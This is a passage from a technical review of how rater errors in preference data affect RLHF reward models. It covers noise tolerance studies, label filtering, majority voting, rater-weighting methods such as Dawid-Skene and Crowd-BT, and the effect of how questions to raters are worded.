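Earlier experiments were similarly encouraging, though their results depend partly on the choice of measure. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed random labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are reversed. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their highest accuracy.

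Those percentages understate the damage because guessing is right half the time. A model that keeps 79% of an original accuracy of 70% is right about 55% of the time, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, which lost more than the 350-million-parameter one. This counts against the idea, suggested by Wu's two models, that larger reward models tolerate more errors. Shen and colleagues also found that errors pushed the models' predictions towards 50%, as expected from the formula for random errors, and did not reverse them.

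In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a language model with DPO on labels containing 5 to 50% errors. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct and used it to judge how often the trained model beat the original model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

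The steeper loss near 50% makes sense when the number of labels is fixed, because the number needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches 50%.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: purely random swaps, choices that became less reliable when responses were close, and choices based on an imperfect estimate of each response's quality. All three did similar harm at the same overall error rate. But the correct label always remained more likely than the wrong one on each pair, so the experiment did not include mistakes that most raters share.

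These models are small and old by current standards. More recently, *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model after replacing some of its labels with random ones. Randomising half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong. The model's score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with 25% randomised, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%.

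*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 simulated choices, of which 33.6% differed from what a perfectly consistent rater would have chosen. The reward still followed the predicted trend, though less closely, and the researchers suspect more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out. The Bradley–Terry formula generated these errors, so most were on closely matched pairs, where errors matter least.

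Other work reports much lower tolerance. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which a 10% error rate significantly harmed reinforcement learning, and found that some competing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the error rate rose to 20%. The paper concerns sequences of actions in control problems, which often have far fewer labels than HH-RLHF. The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the number of labels, the task and whether one measures accuracy, score gaps or the final model's behaviour.

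### Real errors are not random swaps

Swapping labels at random is still a standard way to imitate rater error, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). The method is convenient but gives every pair the same chance of a wrong label, whether the responses differ in tone or in the dose of an unfamiliar drug. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the chance of an error depends on the item, and that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

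Labels from real people can be wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human choices with the programmed reward in two datasets from a simulated manipulation task. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other. When the researchers added random errors to labels for other tasks, every method that learned from preferences did worse as the error rate approached 50%.

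People may have disagreed with the programmed reward for good reasons, or because the reward counted details that were hard to see. But if the reward is what the developer wants, more labels of this kind won't help.

### Can a reward model find its own bad labels?

Many developers would rather remove or correct bad labels than tolerate them. One way to find bad labels is to train several reward models and look for labels that contradict the models' scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. In about 25% of pairs, the response that the crowdworker had rejected got the higher average score across the ten models.

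Some gaps were almost zero. In one case, a user had asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into ten equal slices by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest slices did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the lowest two slices improved the results. As a check, they had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the gap most strongly supported their choice, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the gap most strongly opposed it.

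GPT-4's verdicts suggest that many of the rejected labels were mistakes. But 25% is not an estimate of the error rate, because some of those labels may be sincere minority votes. Reversing those minority votes would make the vote look unanimous and hide how close the responses were.

The method is also circular, because the ten models learn what counts as suspicious from the labels they are checking. In the earlier example where 44% of raters chose the correct response, an ensemble that learned the majority's preference would reject the correct labels. Reversing them would raise the share of labels favoring the false response from 56% to 100%.

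A later test gives some support to reversing labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model rejected, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more over their starting point than models trained on the originals. The researchers then treated the altered labels as correct in all their other experiments, so any correct minority label they had reversed counted as an error.

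Automatic estimates of label errors also vary too widely to take literally. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look inconsistent with the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but only 3.6% of HelpSteer. They list 321,600 HH-RLHF items, twice the number of pairs, which suggests that the program evaluated each response separately. A good response can lose to a better one, so the program may have flagged its label as a mistake even when the rater chose correctly.

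### Keeping only the clearest pairs

Instead of looking for wrong labels, developers can drop the pairs that a reward model finds close. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF and calculated each pair's Preference Difference, the absolute gap between its two scores:

$$PD = |r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|.$$

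They kept the pairs with the largest differences, trained a new reward model on them and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared the language model's answers with the responses crowdworkers had chosen. The table gives each method's best win rate across several dataset sizes.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
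| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filter beat random subsets by 6 to 9 points. This comparison is fairer than the one with the full dataset because the filter and the random subsets both had several chances to produce a good result. Keeping too little data generally reduced the benefit, and Lin and colleagues think this is because the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference. Wu's finding that close pairs matter most is hard to reconcile with the gain from dropping them, or with the fact that Wang's team could teach a reward model almost nothing from them.

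Because the formula uses the absolute gap, the filter removes pairs with a small gap but keeps those where the initial model's scores strongly contradict the label. It would not correct a mistake that most raters share, because if raters strongly favored a fluent falsehood, the gap would be large and the pair would stay in the dataset.

Gao and colleagues found that whether filtering out low-confidence pairs helps depends on the type of labeling error. Filtering improved training when errors were concentrated on pairs whose responses were close in quality, even though the best threshold removed more than half the data. It did not help when labels were swapped at random, because errors were just as common among the remaining pairs. Their result is optimistic because they measured confidence with the reward model they had defined as the truth, whereas a real developer can only estimate the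 true reward.

### When high agreement did not help

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple found little benefit from keeping only the pairs on which raters agreed most. They used crowdworkers' labels to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty crowdworkers judged each pair of video clips, and the majority decided the label. From the first 200 pairs, the researchers trained separate reward models on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest and 100 chosen at random. They then scored the figure's performance, with 1 meaning that it did as well as a figure trained on the task's true reward.

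| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were clearly worst, but those with the highest agreement beat the random selection only on running, and by a small margin. The experiment was small, and 27 pairs were in both the high- and low-agreement groups because crowdworkers could not label some of the 200.

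This is consistent with the Preference Difference result because the labels were very different. HH-RLHF has one label per pair. If 55% of people prefer the better of two responses, a single label is right 55% of the time, while a majority of 50 people is right about 76% of the time. Dropping close pairs from HH-RLHF therefore removes many errors. In the crowd study, dropping close pairs removed fewer errors and also discarded useful examples of small differences.

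Agreement was also a poor guide to quality over the whole experiment. Across ten rounds of labelling, kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 as the figure's movements improved. Yet after the last round, figures trained on crowd labels scored 0.61 on standing and 0.80 on walking, while those trained on labels calculated from the true reward scored 0.96 and 0.91. One figure that the crowd had trained to walk was running instead, with both feet leaving the ground.

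### Why held-out labels cannot reveal shared errors

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of its training data. This test shows whether the model can predict new choices by the same kind of rater, but not whether those choices are right.

Take the earlier example, in which 56% of raters choose a fluent falsehood on a tenth of pairs and 85% choose the better response on the rest. Suppose that one reward model always sides with the majority and another always scores the better response higher. Their accuracy on held-out labels would be

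$$0.1 \times 0.56 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 82.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.44 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 80.9\%.$$

The model that is always right gets the lower score. A larger test set would make the developer more certain of choosing the wrong model. Random errors in the test labels are less harmful, because they lower both models' scores without changing which one scores higher.

Held-out accuracy can miss other differences too. The reward models that Lin and colleagues trained on filtered data had about the same test accuracy as those trained on random subsets, but they produced better language models according to GPT-4.

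Still, a reward model's accuracy on human choices can predict which language models people will like. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train separate copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The best predictor of a copy's popularity was its reward model's accuracy on earlier votes from the site. Among the nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular copies.

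But the site's users supplied both the test labels and the final votes, so a reward model that repeated an error they shared would be counted as right on both. Frick and colleagues therefore also tested the reward models on pairs in which an automatic check had identified one answer as correct and the other as wrong. The nine models picked the correct answer in 63 to 79% of mathematics pairs but only 53 to 59% of pairs on graduate-level science, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward models may have lacked the scientific knowledge themselves, so this doesn't prove that raters' ignorance was to blame. But the test revealed a weakness that would not have shown up in votes from people who also couldn't judge the science.

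A check against a specialist's labels can be small if the developer knows which pairs to include. On the pairs with the fluent falsehood, a reward model that follows the majority would agree with 56% of the raters' labels and none of the specialist's.

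## Can more labels per pair, or weighting the raters, correct the errors?

A developer who doubts single labels can ask several people about each pair and use the majority's choice. If five raters judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

Five raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If each is right only 44% of the time, as in the earlier example where most raters missed a factual error, the majority is right 39% of the time.

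Shared mistakes reduce the benefit even when raters are usually right. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on seven pairs in ten, but a misleading cue cuts this to 25% on the other three. Their average accuracy is still 60%.

| Raters per pair | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 44% of the time | Right 60% on average, with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 39% | 66% |
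| 25 | 85% | 27% | 70% |

In the last column, accuracy can never exceed 70%, the share of pairs on which most raters tend to be right. On the remaining pairs, extra votes make the result worse. A developer who knew only that raters average 60% accuracy would expect 25 raters to reach 85%. That expectation depends on different workers judging independently, which *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) explicitly assumes. The assumption is reasonable for accidental clicks, but not for low-information raters who all prefer the longer response.

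### Scoring the raters

A majority vote also counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answers. Their method first estimates the correct labels, perhaps by majority vote, then scores each rater by how often she agrees with those estimates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to raters with high scores, and repeats the process until the results barely change.

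For a choice between two responses, a rater who is right with probability $\eta$ gets a weight of

$$\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one rater of the first kind can outvote five of the second. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so her vote for A counts as a vote for B.

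Suppose that Dina always picks the better response, Emil guesses, and Farah has misread the instructions and always picks the worse one.

| Pair | Better response | Dina | Emil | Farah | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | B |
| Number right | | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If a specialist has supplied the second column, the developer can score the raters directly. Four pairs are too few to call anyone perfect, so it is common to add one right and one wrong answer to each record. The estimated accuracies are then 5/6 for Dina, 3/6 for Emil and 1/6 for Farah, and their weights are 1.6, 0 and −1.6. On a fifth pair, Dina chooses A while Emil and Farah choose B, so a majority vote would pick B. In the weighted vote, Emil's choice has no effect and Farah's counts towards A, which puts the chance that A is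 better at 96%.

Without the specialist, the method fails on this table. Dina and Farah always choose opposite answers, so the majority is whatever Emil chose. Emil therefore agrees with the majority on all four pairs, while Dina and Farah each agree on only two, and the method gives all the weight to Emil, who is guessing. With two more raters like Dina, the majority would be right on every pair, and the method would discount Emil and reverse Farah's labels without the specialist's help.

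### From votes to rewards

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with the Bradley–Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, rater $k$ follows the true order with probability $\eta_k$ and reverses it otherwise:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_j - r_i).$$

The method estimates the rewards and the raters' reliability together. Each item has the same reward in every comparison, so the method can compare raters who never judged the same pair. If other raters preferred A to C and C to B, the method treats a rater who prefers B to A as somewhat less reliable, even if nobody else compared A and B.

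Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 4,000 simulated labels from 100 raters. When raters followed the true order 67% of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 86.9% of item pairs correctly, compared with 80.0% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When they followed it only 33% of the time, Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% correctly, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary model. Its starting settings treated every rater as reliable, and it learned a nearly reversed ranking. Scoring each rater first on five pairs with known answers raised its accuracy to 89.7%.

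The gain on real labels was smaller. When 624 crowdworkers judged which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Each crowdworker made about 20 judgments, which is little evidence for scoring an individual. Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, probably in part because a person can easily make so few judgments without a clear mistake.

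### What recent versions add

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe raters differently. They multiply the reward gap by the rater's competence $\beta_k$, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k\,(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

Under this formula, a mediocre rater often mislabels close pairs but gets most of the obvious ones right. Under Crowd-BT, her error rate also falls as pairs become more obvious, but never below $1-\eta_k$. With a reward gap of 1, a rater with $\beta_k = 0.5$ chooses the better response 62% of the time, and one with $\eta_k = 0.8$ chooses it 64% of the time. With a gap of 4, the figures are 88% and 79%.

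The choice of formula made little difference on real data. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.17%, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model 79.01%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap, so few bad raters remained. On a version of the reading data, Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, the new method 69.6%, and the ordinary model 68.0%.

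The methods' results diverged when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the age data. Some spammers chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the spammers' share rose to 44.4%, the performance of the methods that scored raters declined much less than the ordinary model's did. But in simulations with few labels and no deliberately wrong raters, scoring the raters did slightly worse than treating them all alike, because the extra estimates added noise.

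Most preference datasets compare each response only once, so there is no fixed list of items to rank. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model can take the place of that list. The method learns one trust value for each rater, which works like $\beta_k$, along with a neural network that scores any behaviour. Every rater's labels train the same network, so raters can be compared even if no two of them judged the same pair. The developer only has to record who supplied each label, which most public datasets don't do.

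The tests of this method used simulated robots and simulated raters. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters always preferred the worse attempt. The method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The success rate of a standard method that trusted all four raters equally stayed near zero. In a walking task with little feedback, replacing a random rater with one who always preferred the worse attempt usually improved the result, because consistently wrong labels are as informative as correct ones.

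These simulated raters gave reversed labels on every subject, which a real crowdworker is unlikely to do. If a tenth of the pairs were about drug doses, a rater who was right on only 20% of those and 90% of the rest would have an overall accuracy of 83%. A method with one score per rater would give her mistaken votes about doses the same high weight as her correct votes on other subjects. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single value can't capture expertise that varies with context, and leave that problem to future work.

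*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) brought rater scoring to language models. The method estimates the chance that each label is correct from the rater's record and the model's current prediction, and weights the label accordingly. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, adding the method to DPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test judged by a language model, from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

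The largest gain in win rate, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came on a different dataset without rater identities. There the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one rater, so the method could only discount labels that were unlikely under the model itself. With other values for two of the settings, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, a smaller improvement over ordinary DPO. Because the judge was a language model, these results are weak evidence of whether the trained models became more accurate on subjects that crowdworkers don't understand.

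### Why an informed minority can look unreliable

All these methods infer reliability from agreement, but we can't tell from the labels alone which side is right. In the formula with $\beta_k$, reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's competence leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Three honest raters and one reversed rater therefore produce the same data as three reversed raters and one honest one would if the true rewards had the opposite sign.

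Hosseini and colleagues' method relies on the majority of raters to determine which direction is correct. Training starts with equal rewards and equal trust in each rater, so the first step is in effect an unweighted vote, and later steps reinforce its result. The method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three reversed. With ten raters, it succeeded about 99% of the time when the reliable raters outnumbered the reversed ones, and close to half the time when the numbers were equal.

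A well-meaning majority can also cause this failure. In the earlier example of 100 pairs about drug doses, the more detailed response was correct in only 35. Suppose four laypeople always choose the more detailed response, and a pharmacist always chooses the correct one. The laypeople agree with the majority every time and get top scores. The pharmacist agrees with it on only 35 pairs, which is worse than chance, so the method counts her votes in reverse. A plain majority vote would choose the same wrong responses, but it would at least record her dissent.

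In a mixed dataset, the pharmacist would agree with the others on most subjects and keep a fairly good score, but her votes on doses could still lose their force. In the method of Cao and colleagues, if the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $p$ and her reliability is $\eta$, the chance that her label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

Suppose the model has learned to prefer fluent text and gives the correct response a 20% chance of being better. If the pharmacist's estimated reliability is 75%, $w$ is 43%, and training leans slightly towards the response she rejected. The researchers warn that the method could become confident in incorrect labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

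Expert labels can help correct for bad raters. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) compared methods for combining labels, using simulated crowds on a chess dataset. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three others all lost accuracy steeply once the share of bad raters passed a certain point. The paper's own method, which has experts label a small part of the data and scores each crowdworker against those labels, tolerated more bad raters before its accuracy fell.

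The choice of trusted pairs matters as much as their number. Five were enough in the simulation by Chen and colleagues because each simulated rater was equally reliable on every pair. A real rater could label five easy pairs correctly and still know nothing about drug doses. A random sample of 50 pairs would contain only about five from a subject that makes up a tenth of the data. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi offer a version that groups similar items and takes the same number from each group, which would include more pairs from a small but difficult subject.

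Developers who have no expert to supply trusted answers could derive them from agreement among raters. Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten people have judged and on which at least 90% agree. This would catch spammers, but where nearly everyone makes the same mistake, it would treat that mistake as the correct answer when judging raters.

### When nobody is wrong

Dawid and Skene's approach assumes that each item has one correct label, but Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came from differences in taste or from unclear requests. By their definition, which leaves out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 20% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined, both responses declined the request and raters differed over which refusal was better.

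Scoring the raters can erase such differences. If 70% of people always prefer a longer answer and 30% always prefer a shorter one, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of 0.85, which reflects the split. Crowd-BT can fit the same votes better by rating the longer answer as far superior and treating the 30% as raters who reverse their labels. It then counts their votes for the shorter answer as votes for the longer one, so everyone appears to prefer longer answers.

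Taking a majority vote before training has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on new pairs. On average, it gave the higher-scoring response a 79% chance of winning when raters had agreed and an 80% chance when they had disagreed. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, so the model's predictions became less confident overall but still didn't distinguish the pairs that divided raters.

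Their remedy, like the model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a range of scores for each response, but it learns from several votes on each pair. It was better at telling pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it doesn't establish why people disagree. The pharmacist and the person who likes short answers would both appear as variation in opinion, although a developer should follow the pharmacist and might reasonably satisfy the other person only when she is the user.

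Repeat agreement could separate these two from a guesser. All three often disagree with the majority, but only the guesser would also contradict her own earlier labels. Weighting raters by their own consistency would therefore avoid down-weighting a well-informed dissenter. It would also give full weight to the layperson who always picks the more detailed answer, so it can't replace checking labels against trusted answers on questions of fact.

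### Repeated labels or new pairs?

When errors are random, money is usually better spent on labeling new pairs than on relabeling old ones. As shown earlier, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels a reward model needs by $1/(1-2e)^2$. With single labels that are right 60% of the time, the developer needs 25 times as many labels as with perfect ones. Majorities of five are right 68% of the time, so she needs only 7.5 times as many pairs, but each pair needs five labels. She therefore buys 37.5 times as many labels, which raises the cost by half. The increase is larger with better raters. If each is right 90% of the time, majorities of five cost more than three times as much as single labels.

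Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided 4,000 simulated labels in three ways among pairs drawn from 100 items.

| How the 4,000 labels were used | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| 400 pairs, ten labels each | 80.4% | 89.4% |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.8% | 80.3% |

Collecting 20 labels per pair instead of one barely improved the estimates of the raters' reliability either, raising their correlation with the true values from 0.95 to 0.97. But each item in the first row appeared in about 80 comparisons, so the method could check the raters against one another many times. Where each response appears only once, the reward model has to link comparisons through features that responses share, and the advantage of new pairs may be smaller.

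A developer who collects repeated labels should train on all of them. On the real reading data, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to every vote gave 68.2% accuracy, compared with 66.9% when the votes on each pair were first reduced to a majority label. A majority label omits the size of the minority, so a three-to-two vote is treated the same as a unanimous one.

The budget need not be spread evenly. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, choose the next comparison after each answer, because some workers are more reliable and some pairs more ambiguous. One version of Crowd-BT also does this. It sometimes tests a rater with a pair whose answer already seems clear, and otherwise selects the pairs whose answers are least certain. In a simulation without these tests, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because bad raters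 kept receiving work.

On the reading task, this version reached 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. The best accuracy was about 70%, so this version reached about 63%, only 13 points above guessing. The saving in labels is still useful for someone who needs only a rough ranking.

Repeated labels are more valuable for test data, where a developer wants to know how opinion divides on each pair, and for subjects with few suitable prompts. They can also help her decide which pairs to send to a specialist. In the earlier example, 56% of raters chose a fluent falsehood on some pairs, and 85% chose the better response on the rest. With five raters per pair, at least one would dissent on 93% of the pairs with a falsehood and 56% of the others, so a split vote is a useful but imperfect warning. But if 90% of raters chose the falsehood, only 41% of those pairs would show any dissent, a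 smaller share than among the other pairs. A specialist who reviewed only the disputed pairs would then miss most of these falsehoods, so she should also check some pairs on which all the raters agreed.

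## Do better questions, expert raters or AI assistance improve the labels?

More votes can't supply knowledge that the raters lack, and weighting the votes works reliably only if the developer has some trusted answers. She can also try to improve each label before combining them, by asking a better question, hiring people who know the subject, or letting raters use search engines and AI models while they judge.

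### Changing the question

The most relevant experiments on wording and training used a driving game instead of text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people learned how the game was scored and then compared pairs of short drives. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

Raters who know these scores can still apply them in two ways. They can count the points a drive earned, or they can ask how far the drive fell short of the best possible driving, which is called its regret:

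$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (\text{points earned} + V_{\text{end}}),$$

where $V$ is the best total still available from a position. Suppose a car starts five moves from the destination, so that $V_{\text{start}}$ is 45. Drive A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. It earns −2 points and ends eight moves away, with a regret of $45 - (-2 + 42) = 5$. Drive B goes three moves the right way. It earns −3 points, with a regret of $45 - (-3 + 48) = 0$. A rater who counts points prefers A, and one who considers regret prefers B. If the learning algorithm assumes one rule and the raters follow the other, it will learn the wrong rewards.

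The researchers tried three ways of getting raters to follow a chosen rule. They showed some raters the points or the regret for each drive, taught others to calculate one of these measures, and changed only the question for a third set. The table compares each group with an untreated one.

| What the researchers changed | Rule | People per group | Did choices follow the rule more? | Was the learned reward better? |
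|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figure on screen | Points | about 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the figure on screen | Regret | about 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave lessons in the same game | Points | 10 | Yes | No |
| Gave lessons in the same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave lessons, then switched to a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gave lessons, then switched to a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
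| Reworded the question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the figures was effective, but it is not possible in a real project, because a developer who already knew the true reward would not need raters. Rewording the question is the easiest of the three methods. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret.

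A question's wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question the researchers wrote to encourage a third rule instead moved people significantly towards regret. A developer should therefore test a new question on raters before using it for a whole dataset.

These results don't show how to word a question about text. A chatbot's answer usually counts as a single step, which removes most of the difference between the two rules. The groups were also small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a formal test.

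### Were the trained raters better informed?

Everyone in the driving study had learned the same scoring, so the lessons mainly changed how people used what they knew. One group learned to prefer drives like A and another to prefer drives like B. These rules contradict each other, yet each group became more uniform in its choices, so the uniformity isn't evidence that either group judged better.

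Following the rule more closely didn't reliably produce a better reward either. After lessons in counting points, people's choices fit the rule much better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in how the algorithm learns from point totals. After switching to a new game, people taught about regret followed the rule no more closely than the untreated group, yet their labels produced a better reward. The researchers suspect these raters didn't follow the rule more closely because calculating regret had tired them, and they did report more trouble concentrating than those taught to count points.

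Filtering the ratings can also raise agreement, without any change in the raters. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected ratings of response pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The raw ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.489, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

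Suppose five raters give a pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The three most similar ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the second response wins and the other two ratings are discarded. If the raters who gave −2 were the only ones who noticed a factual error, the label is wrong even though the remaining ratings agree closely. Keeping only the three most similar ratings would raise agreement even among people who chose at random.

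Experts can also become more uniform. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes a dataset of summaries on which experts at first agreed with one another less than crowdworkers did (0.413 against 0.492). In a second round, the experts' agreement rose to 0.713. It could have risen this way whether they corrected real mistakes or settled on a shared convention.

A developer could test whether training makes raters better informed or only teaches them a convention by giving trained and untrained raters pairs with planted errors, including some on subjects that the training did not cover. Trained raters would catch more of the errors if they were better informed, whereas learning a convention would only make them agree with each other more.

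### Reasons, strength and "I can't tell"

NVIDIA's raters also wrote a justification for each choice. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a justification before naming the better response, and another to name the better response only. The model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and the other scored 90.0. The justifications therefore didn't help the model, at least with about 6,600 pairs of free-form comments. We can't tell from this study whether writing them helped the raters, because every rater had to write one, but Wu's choice-blindness experiment gives some reason to doubt that it did.

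Asking how strongly raters preferred a response was more useful. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A "much better" label ($m = 3$) then counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one ($m = 1$). This weighting raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, and raters make only one more decision per pair. The weighting also fits the limited evidence that raters repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. But a label from a layperson who is confidently wrong about a drug dose would also get triple weight.

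The NVIDIA scale had no option for a tie, because the team wanted raters to look more closely at small differences. When raters disagreed about which response was better, their average score still often rounded to zero, which is a tie, and the team dropped 22% of the pairs for this reason. Raters could skip a pair they felt unable to judge, or mark both responses as too poor to compare.

A tie and an "I can't tell" mean different things, and the driving study treated them differently. It counted a tie as half a vote for each side, which gives a loss of

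$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. This loss is lowest when the gap is zero, so a tie pulls the two scores together. The researchers left out "can't tell" answers altogether. That is sensible, because a pharmacist who calls two correct doses equally good has supplied information, and a layperson who can't judge them has not.

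An "I can't tell" option could let a correct answer win when it would otherwise lose. In the earlier example, 20% of raters notice a factual error, and the correct response gets only 44% of the votes. If there are 100 raters and half of the 80 uninformed ones abstain, the correct response gets 20 votes from informed raters and 12 from uninformed raters, and wins with 32 of 60 votes (53%). Here, it wins as long as more than three in eight of the uninformed raters abstain.

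An option to abstain improves the labels only if raters recognise when they don't know enough to judge. A rater may abstain when a pair concerns a drug they have never heard of, but probably won't if they find a confident explanation convincing. A crowdworker who earns nothing for a skipped pair also has a reason to guess.

Hidden repeats could help a developer choose between two versions of a question. If raters repeated 70% of their choices with one wording and 75% with the other, she would need about 1,250 repeats of each to detect the difference reliably. At 50 cents a label, that would cost roughly $625 per version. She should also include pairs with trusted answers, since the more consistent wording may not be the more accurate one.

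### What experts cost

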